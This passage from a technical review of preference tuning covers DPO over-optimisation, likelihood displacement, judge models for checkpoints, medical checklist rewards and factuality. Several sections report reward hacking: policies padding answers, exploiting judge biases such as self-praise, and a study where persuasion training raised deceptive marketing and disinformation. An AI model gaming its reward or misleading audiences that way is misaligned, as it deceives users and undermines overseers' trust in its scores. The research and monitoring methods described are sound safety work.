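*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the pattern on general chat with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. DPO win rates rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The decline came much later than in the 2024 summaries, so stopping after a fixed number of epochs is not a safe rule. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was also not the best one available.

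One remedy is to train several small adapters on separate parts of the data and favour answers that every adapter gives a reasonable probability. With Llama, this method won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model, while DPO with an added SFT term won 69.7%. Generating each answer takes longer because it requires running all the adapters.

### When both answers become less probable

The DPO loss can stay the same while the chosen answer becomes less probable. With β at 0.1, log-probability changes of +3 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one give a scaled margin of 0.9, and so do changes of −3 and −12. In the second case, both answers have lost probability, which must have gone to answers outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good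 as the chosen one, such as the same advice in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely.

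A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that partly encodes its meaning. Training pushes the model along the difference between the vectors for the chosen and rejected words. If the two words mean nearly the same thing, the shared meaning cancels out, and what remains may point towards unrelated or even opposite words.

Razin and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the model's refusal rate on those same prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs of fever replies that both recommend emergency care for the baby and differ only in wording might carry a similar risk, but nobody in this literature has tested that.

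### A score for risky pairs

Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, that flags the pairs most likely to cause displacement. At each step through an answer, the model produces an internal vector. Adding up these vectors gives a total C for the chosen answer and a total R for the rejected one. The score is

C·R − C·C

where the dot is the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A high score means a risky pair. If R points in the same direction as C and is half as long, the score is negative. It is zero if they are equal, and positive if R is twice as long. This helps to explain why high-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one.

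To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. So the near-miss pairs that worked well in translation and medical imaging, such as a pair that differs only in "left" and "right", aren't dangerous just because their texts look alike. The developer has to compute the score with the model in question, which takes one pass over the data.

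In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues stopped the refusal rate from dropping by filtering the data to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rate dropped again when they kept more. A clinic with 1,000 pairs would be left with only 50 to 150. It would do better to inspect the highest-scoring pairs first and replace rejected answers that are as good as the chosen ones. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though filtering raised refusals more.

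### Whether a falling probability is a bad sign

Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall in the probability of the chosen answers is normal. If SFT has already trained the reference model on those answers, their probability starts high, and almost any movement away from the reference model lowers it. In their runs, win rates first improved as this probability fell, and declined only after a certain point.

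In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter customer-service agent on 161 preference pairs, using 16 DPO configurations. The agent improved when training kept the chosen actions more probable than under the reference model, but got worse when their probability fell below that level, even if the margin between chosen and rejected actions was wider.

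Different starting points may explain the disagreement. Tang took the chosen actions from the agent's own successful runs, so no earlier imitation stage had inflated their probability. A developer who has just run SFT on the chosen answers can expect their probability to fall moderately, but without that SFT, any fall is a reason to check the answers.

An early rise in the probability of chosen answers does not rule out over-optimisation later in training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that under DPO this probability rises slowly and then falls, while the probability of rejected answers falls throughout. *ACPO* (2026) found the same pattern in models that handle images and text, with a marked decline after step 1,000.

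### When the chosen answers become too probable

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found that models usually performed best when they gave the chosen answers a middling probability. Raising that probability further, or widening the margin over the rejected answers, often made the model worse. They trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC, then used a reward model to judge the answers against those of other models.

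An SFT term doesn't remove this risk, because it can raise the probability of the chosen answers too far. Models that gave those answers higher probability recalled facts better on two sets of general-knowledge questions but wrote less varied answers. For a drug reference tool, a developer might reasonably accept less variety.

Shi and colleagues also offer two warning signs. The first is a downturn in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over its ten likeliest next tokens. Suppose the chosen fever replies give an age limit of "three" months, and the only serious alternative is "six":

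| Stage | "three" | "six" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 20% | 0.72 |
| Later | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Later still | 20% | 80% | 0.72 |

Entropy rises while the chosen token loses its lead and falls once another token has overtaken it. In the DPO and IPO runs, answer quality often began to drop at about this turning point. The first and last entropy readings in the example are the same, so the developer has to plot the whole curve to see the turn.

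The second sign is a fall in the combined probability of the top ten tokens. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often and may switch language mid-answer. This happened with the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising and gave no warning.

### Choosing a judge for the checkpoints

Specialists don't have time to compare twenty checkpoints, so a judge model has to make most of the comparisons. It should be a different model from the one that labelled the training data, because the policy may have learned to exploit the labelling model's mistakes.

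High accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough to recommend a judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to agree with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of human-written stories. Each judge then labelled new pairs that a policy generated during DPO training. Judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered directly produced the policy with the higher peak.

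One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The corresponding policy trained with a direct judge peaked at 961.

The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the result is a good reason to have experts recheck the judge model on answers from late checkpoints, which may differ greatly from the answers used to validate it.

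### What to monitor

The developer should take these readings on prompts kept out of training:

| Reading | What it warns of | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Expert preference between a checkpoint and the starting model | Worse answers, whatever the cause | With few comparisons, chance can hide or mimic a change; experts may also favour length or polish |
| Log-probability of chosen answers | Displacement, if it falls a long way | A moderate fall is normal after SFT on the same answers; a very high value can also be harmful |
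| KL divergence from the reference model | Drift beyond what the preference data can support | A small change can be dangerous; values are not comparable between training methods |
| Answer length | Padding, or a style copied from the chosen answers | Some better answers need more words; quality can fall while length stays steady |
| Entropy of the ten likeliest tokens | Other tokens overtaking those in the chosen answers, if it turns down | It can keep rising while quality falls, so the top ten's combined probability needs tracking too |

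To estimate KL divergence in a DPO run, the developer can sample an answer from the policy for each of a few hundred prompts, calculate the answer's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and average the results.

Frequent evaluation during training is worthwhile because it can help a stopping rule save more computing. *EvalStop* (2026) tested such a rule on what appear to be simulated training jobs. The rule saved 24% of the planned computing when models were evaluated after every 5% of training, but less than 1% when they were evaluated after every 30%. An alternative rule, which stopped jobs when the training loss levelled off, was right only about 52% of the time.

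### Picking a checkpoint

The lowest validation loss is a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint, because the one chosen can be too early or too late. Barla and colleagues found that using it led to an inferior DPO checkpoint. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), the loss was lowest near step 600 for three fine-tuned agents, but two of them completed the most tasks at step 1,396. For its DPO runs, the study saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and chose by accuracy on development tasks.

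The highest validation score can also mislead, because it is partly due to luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and experts make 100 separate comparisons for each, the best-looking one will appear about eight points better than it is. *SelfOp* (2026) had this problem when optimising security agents by a different method. The version with the best validation accuracy, 62.5%, scored 51% on the test set, where another version scored 56.2%.

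A sound procedure is to use the judge model to find a range of steps where the win rate is high and steady, then drop any checkpoint that shows a warning sign from the table. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a useful refinement, keeping only the checkpoints with high validation rewards that also score close to the best after a correction for length. Experts can then compare the two or three remaining candidates with the starting model in a blinded test. The figure to report comes from a separate set of prompts that has not been used until then.

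If two checkpoints are about equally good, the earlier one is safer because it has drifted less. Stopping slightly late usually does little harm. In a toy calculation in *Critical-State RL* (2026), a stopping rule based on true quality ended training at about step 9 with a score of 0.560, while one based on the proxy ended it at about step 19 with a score of 0.547. Training on to step 60 lowered the score to 0.449.

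If the developer plans further reinforcement learning, the model must still be able to produce a variety of good answers. *Thomson* (2026) tests this by sampling several answers per prompt and scoring the best, which can reveal a narrowing in the range of answers that the average score does not show. A model can also win comparisons while its confidence becomes less reliable, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration checks alongside human judgements.

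Developers should include the starting model when choosing a checkpoint, because a training run may produce no good ones. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) used DPO to teach a model when to call software tools for genomics questions. At every checkpoint and all three values of β, the model almost stopped calling tools, and its accuracy stayed near 39%, about what it scored without tools. GRPO reached 45.5%. A developer who finds no good checkpoint should keep the starting model and change the preference pairs or the objective before training again.

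## Training against expert checklists

Checklists let developers use reinforcement learning on questions with no single right answer. Training against a checklist reliably raises the model's score on it, but in medicine it has also produced long answers that other judges rate below those the model gave before checklist training. A more accurate judge model, criteria that must be met together and a penalty for unnecessary text each reduce this problem. The trained models in these studies had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and language models did nearly all the judging.

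### How a checklist becomes a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge model decides whether each criterion is true of the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues turn these decisions into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / sum of all weights, ignoring signs

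Here is an invented checklist for the parent who writes that a baby has a fever:

| Criterion | Weight | True of answer A | True of answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when a baby with a fever needs emergency care | 10 | Yes | No |
| Asks the baby's age and temperature | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists common causes of fever | 5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends fluids | 4 | No | Yes |
| Recommends light clothing | 3 | No | Yes |
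| Recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for babies | −10 | No | No |

Answer A earns 10 + 8 points for what it includes and 10 for avoiding aspirin. Its total is 28 out of 40, a reward of 0.70. Answer B omits the emergency advice but earns 30 out of 40, a reward of 0.75. If GRPO samples both answers, it will favour B.

Language models write most of the checklists used in training. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 7 to 20 criteria per question and label each one essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). They also tried having the judge read the whole checklist and give the answer a single score from 1 to 10, instead of summing the weighted criteria.

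Using that single score, they compared sources of criteria on 1,000 medical conversations. Policies trained on physicians' criteria scored 34.8%. Policies trained on model-written criteria scored 35.9% if the model writing the criteria had seen a reference answer and 32.0% if it had not. A policy trained with a judge that used no criteria scored 23.9%. A good reference answer may therefore matter more than who writes the checklist, although the test also used a checklist.

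### HealthBench and its consensus criteria

Those 1,000 conversations came from HealthBench, the main public test for medical checklist training. Physicians wrote its criteria. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of all criteria that are true of it, including negative weights, divided by the sum of all positive weights. Answer A would score 18/30, or 60%, and answer B 20/30, or 67%.

HealthBench scores also depend on the judge. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, had three models grade Qwen3-32B on the benchmark's 1,000 hardest conversations. GPT-4.1, the usual judge, gave it 14.7%, Kimi K2 gave it 25.0%, and Qwen3-32B gave itself 28.8%. The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B on its own grades for 4,000 easier conversations. Its score from GPT-4.1 rose to 50.0%, with large gains in completeness, but its answers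 became less concise and harder to read.

Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 consensus criteria apply to many. They cover, for example, whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear, asks for missing facts and expresses uncertainty properly. Both criteria that the 10,890-character fever reply failed were consensus criteria.

The consensus criteria are few and general, so they are a useful check on a policy trained against long, specific checklists. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used them this way, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. The judge scored 0.62 on a balanced measure of agreement with physicians' labels, which has a maximum of 1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It was weakest at judging whether an answer's complexity suited the question, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57.

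### When the judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much the judge matters by training Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers for comparison but did not influence the training. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

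Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine under the weak judge.

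The 65% covers only newly earned credit, so it doesn't mean that most of the policy's total score was false. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450. Part of the rise from 39% to 65% may reflect shrinking real gains, which would make errors a larger share of new credit.

HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, they rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%.

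GPT-5.4 wrote a short explanation for each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three main kinds:

| Judging error | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for meeting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for an age limit and a temperature; the answer gives only the age |
| Credit for something the answer only implies | 34.6% | The criterion asks for an emergency referral; the answer says fever can be serious |
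| Credit for a related but different statement | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the three-month age limit; the answer says young babies are vulnerable |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong judge, but the different types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A developer can therefore look for the same weaknesses in a strong judge by checking a sample of its decisions on criteria with several parts.

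The panel only approximates expert judgement. Its members scored 79.7 to 80.9 out of 100 for agreement with experts on about 3,200 medical decisions. The strong training judge scored 80.2, within the panel's range, and the weak one scored 76.3. The answers being judged came from older GPT-4 models, so these scores don't show how well any judge handles answers from a policy trained to maximise that judge's scores.

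### A stopping signal without a second judge

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

The developer puts the checklist in the prompt and samples ten answers from the policy. The policy then calculates each answer's average log-probability per token twice, with the checklist in the prompt and without it. The gap is

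average log-probability without the checklist − average log-probability with it

If the averages are −0.9 without the checklist and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's answers to ordinary prompts become more like those it would give with the checklist. The policy has plenty of room to improve in this way. The panel gave the untrained medical model a score of 75% when it had the checklist, about twice the best score the weak judge's policy reached without it.

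The gap tracked the panel's score closely in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so it was not useful as a warning. In medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of panel reward across three policy sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the training judge's peak. The practical benefit was therefore small.

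The gap also can't reveal a poor checklist, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the criteria. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but by then the answers had become worse in ways the checklist did not cover.

### Better checklist scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the strong judge's medical policy had really improved by having the panel compare its answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it could see the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it could not.

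The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the checklist:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The panel's instructions were to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors, which probably made the reversal look larger. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, so a longer answer can lose marks even if the proportion of false claims stays the same. The trained model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for what to include tended to contain more false claims, which is worse for a patient even though the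 proportion of false claims did not tend to be higher.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the checklists left out important faults. Across 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rise was especially steep for criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it, because nobody tested the effect of changing the checklists.

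### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers another explanation, that the harm comes largely from adding up the marks. The study trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical checklists and measured coverage (the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria) and appropriateness (the score on its consensus criteria). Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

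In a repeat of the training, most of the fall in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 steps, when it dropped from 55.8 to 35.9. A developer therefore could not have avoided the fall by choosing a slightly earlier checkpoint.

The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

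reward = total weight of fully satisfied groups / total weight of all groups

For the fever checklist, one group, with a weight of 28, might contain the emergency advice, the questions about age and temperature, and the ban on aspirin. The other, with a weight of 12, might contain causes, fluids and clothing. Answer A then scores 28/40, or 0.70, and answer B falls from 0.75 to 0.30, because general advice no longer makes up for the missing emergency advice.

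A language model also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, such as "fails if it delays urgent care". The judge reads the description and makes one decision for the whole group. This relies on the judge to enforce every part, and judges gave the most undue credit when they had to do this in the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues.

The table shows the medical results for Qwen3-4B:

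| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
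| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, moderate KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 30.5 | 48.0 | 4,900 |

Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 38%. Both methods still left appropriateness well below that of the untrained model. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B, which scored 62.5 for appropriateness before training, 29.5 after training with the weighted sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric.

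Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, which the study takes as evidence that length is not the cause. But the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still have some effect. The choice of judge matters less to the conclusion, since GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores overall but ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness but allowed little gain in coverage. Combining ProRubric with a moderate penalty looks more useful for a cautious developer, because it kept almost half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and lost only six points of appropriateness.

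SFT did even better in this domain. The researchers fine-tuned the model on public example answers, each the best of six by checklist score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score was 35.1, about the same as ProRubric's 34.7. However, the MedQA score fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. The choice of examples also matters. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on HealthBench's own ideal answers, its score on the hardest conversations fell from 19.9% to almost zero.

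### Missing criteria or added marks

The experiments support both explanations, but neither accounts for the whole loss. Grouping the medical criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points over the weighted sum. Keeping the weighted sum but adding one criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking raised it by 8.2 points. ProRubric with that extra criterion reached 43.1, recovering about 60% of the loss.

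The extra criterion closely resembles what the consensus criteria test, so its benefit may be overstated. The result for one overall score is also hard to interpret. A judge who scores the whole answer can deduct marks for padding even if no criterion mentions it, so switching to an overall score may supply missing criteria as well as remove the sum of criterion scores.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to ProRubric still adding up its groups, but one of its experiments counts against this. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, leaving nothing to add up, appropriateness was 36.9, almost the same as with several groups. In about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers in that run, every answer received the same reward, which weakened the training signal, but the answers still grew to 9,600 characters.

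Results outside medicine also suggest that the content of the checklist matters. On a broader measure of appropriateness, the weighted sum lowered scores by 11.2 points in science but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Grouping the science criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 of the lost points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The rewritten groups contain failure clauses, so they change what the judge checks as well as how the marks combine.

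Adding a criterion about unnecessary text doesn't always work. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added two general criteria to medical checklists, one for necessity and one for factual correctness. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.4, the resulting policy beat the untrained model only 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a policy trained on the ordinary checklist. Giving more weight to existing criteria about faults raised the win rate to 8.5%.

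The single extra criterion in the other study may have done better because of its weight. It made up between a sixth and a third of the total, whereas the two general criteria were added to checklists that typically had about 30 others. A developer who adds a rule against padding should give it enough weight that the policy can't make up the lost marks by adding a few easy facts.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

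Ryu and colleagues addressed padding by scoring every sentence. Their reward, FORK, combines recall (the usual checklist score) with precision (the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct).

The judge decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to criteria. Each criterion is worth one credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it. If three sentences recommend fluids, each gets a third of a credit. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer. The judge checks factual correctness separately.

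The basic version of the reward is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose one answer covers 75% of the checklist, but only 5 of its 20 sentences are necessary and correct, so its reward is 0.38. Another answer covers 60%, and 8 of its 10 sentences are necessary and correct, so its reward is 0.69. An ordinary checklist would favour the longer answer.

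With Qwen2.5-7B, the method produced much shorter answers at a small cost in coverage:

| Medical training reward | Recall | Precision | Average length in characters | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Ordinary checklist | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Judge's preference over the untrained model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
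| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

On HealthBench, GPT-5.4 preferred FORK's answers to the untrained model's 74.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the ordinary checklist. A version of FORK that weighted recall slightly more matched the ordinary checklist's coverage, at 35.8%, and had a precision of 49.0%.

FORK's advantage over training on simple preferences was mainly in coverage, since both methods won about two-thirds of comparisons with the untrained model. GPT-5.4 judged the comparisons using the same instructions as the panel in the earlier study, which favour concise answers. With different instructions, FORK's win rate rose to 84.8% and the preference method's to 80.8%, so the improvement over the untrained model doesn't depend on one set of instructions. But physicians did not rate these answers, and both training and testing relied on models to recognise false medical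 claims.

Another result supports the case against adding marks. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean of precision and recall with a simple average, recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, while precision rose by only 2.1 points. The policy could make up for missing content with tidier sentences, just as it had made up for missing emergency advice with easy facts.

### Finding the point where exploitation begins

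A judge may also favour features that no criterion mentions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by giving a judge known biases. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the ordinary checklist score if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, good wishes, self-praise or a particular format. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could tell when the policy started exploiting the bonus.

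They trained Qwen3-4B on medical conversations and on general instructions, with one bias per run. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench, exploitation began around step 68 for good wishes and step 91 for certain words, but only around step 460 for self-praise. The policy tended to exploit a feature sooner if it often appeared in good answers early in training. A developer who inspects only the first few hundred steps could miss the biases that the policy exploits later.

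Self-praise was harmful despite the late start. That policy finished with a HealthBench score of 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the added bias.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find these changes from training logs. Without access to the bonus, it compares early and late answers, looks for a suspicious pattern, counts how often the pattern appears and narrows down when it began. The best version found the change in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps, while two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three. Each run had one strong, artificial bias, and the comparison included only runs where exploitation occurred, so it does not measure the false alarm rate.

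A developer can also regrade the policy's answers with a stronger judge from another model family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, using prompts unlike the training data. It tracks the difference between the two judges' scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. As a remedy, it randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the policy can't keep optimising for the same list.

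### Testing the checklist before training

Some faults in a checklist are visible before training starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
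| Add a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With the weighted sum, a policy could delete the most important advice and still score higher by mentioning one extra item. ProRubric penalised the needless test, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points. One likely reason is that many of the original answers had already failed the relevant group, so they had no points there to lose.

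This test needs only a few hundred answers and the judge model. If deleting the urgent advice lowers the score only slightly more than rewording does, the developer should revise the checklist before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) automates such revisions by using adversarial examples to improve the model that writes the checklists. The developer should also have a clinician check some of the edited answers, since a language model may delete the wrong sentence.

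## Keeping the tuned model factual

Preference tuning makes a model more truthful when the two answers in each pair differ mainly in whether they are true. It can make the model less truthful when judges choose false answers, when the chosen answers contain facts the model has not learned, or when false statements help achieve the goal it is tuned for. The evidence comes from chest X-ray reports, general knowledge and simulated marketing, mostly with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Software and other language models did most of the fact-checking.

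### When judges choose the false answer

A judge who does not know a fact has to rely on other signs of quality, such as fluent or confident writing. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Australia's capital. One answer is Sydney, with some detail about the city, and the other is only "Canberra". A judge who picks the fuller answer trains the model to give the wrong city.

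In one study, researchers ran ordinary DPO on seven models, using pairs from Skywork, a general preference collection. GPT-4o-mini then scored each model's answers to new prompts from 0 to 10 for factuality, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination. DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. For Qwen2-7B, the rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8%.

False chosen answers explain much of the increase in hallucination. For five of the models, the researchers swapped the labels wherever a false answer had beaten a true one, then ran ordinary DPO again. Each model's hallucination rate fell to about the starting model's level or below. This doesn't show why the judges had preferred the false answers. The researchers had also balanced the types of pair in the dataset, so false answers may win more or less often in ordinary preference data.

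Judges who reward completeness can cause similar harm, because longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong. Elhassan and colleagues found that completeness helped predict clinicians' choices. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical checklists, its factual correctness fell.

### Facts the model does not know

Training on a true chosen answer can still make a model less factual if the model lacks the knowledge behind it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts could increase hallucination. For example, if physicians' answers cite trials that the model has never encountered, the model may learn to cite trials without learning which ones exist. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend training on the model's own answers.

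DPO has a further weakness when the model gives the true answer a very low probability. Suppose the true answer has a probability of 1% and a popular false one has 40%. Raising the true answer to 10% has the same effect on DPO's loss as lowering the false one to 4%. If the false answer is lowered, the true answer can stay at 1% while other false answers take up the 36 points. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO tends to lower the false answer rather than raise the true one when the true answer starts with a very low probability.

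One study tested DPO on three models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, accuracy fell for all three, with Llama 3 8B dropping from 23.7% to 15.7%. On another set, drawn from Wikidata, accuracy rose for all three, with Llama 3 8B climbing from 27.6% to 54.4%.

The models' starting knowledge may explain the difference. Before training, Llama's most probable answers included the correct one for 74% of the Wikidata questions but only 49% of the PopQA ones. DPO lowered both figures, so it narrowed the range of answers. That helps only if the correct answer is already a strong candidate. This fits what Rahman and colleagues found in their small medical model, where DPO sharpened existing distinctions but added little knowledge.

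Liu and colleagues also added a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the true answer. With this term, Llama's accuracy reached 50.2% on PopQA and 64.7% on Wikidata. A developer who needs to teach new facts should therefore include such a term, or teach the facts before preference tuning.

### When falsehood serves the goal

Some developers want a model that sells, persuades or holds attention, and a false statement can help with all of these. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audiences by playing 20 different people and choosing between two messages. El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the winning messages. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The training signal was a preference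 between two answers, although they did not use DPO.

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. In the detailed results, only the social media figures come from the same model and training method. The sales figures combine two training methods, and the election figures combine two models. The gains measure how far the trained model's share of wins against the original exceeded 50%, not changes in sales or votes.

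The table below gives matched results for text feedback. GPT-4o judged which messages were misleading.

| Task and model | Wins above 50% | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
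| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

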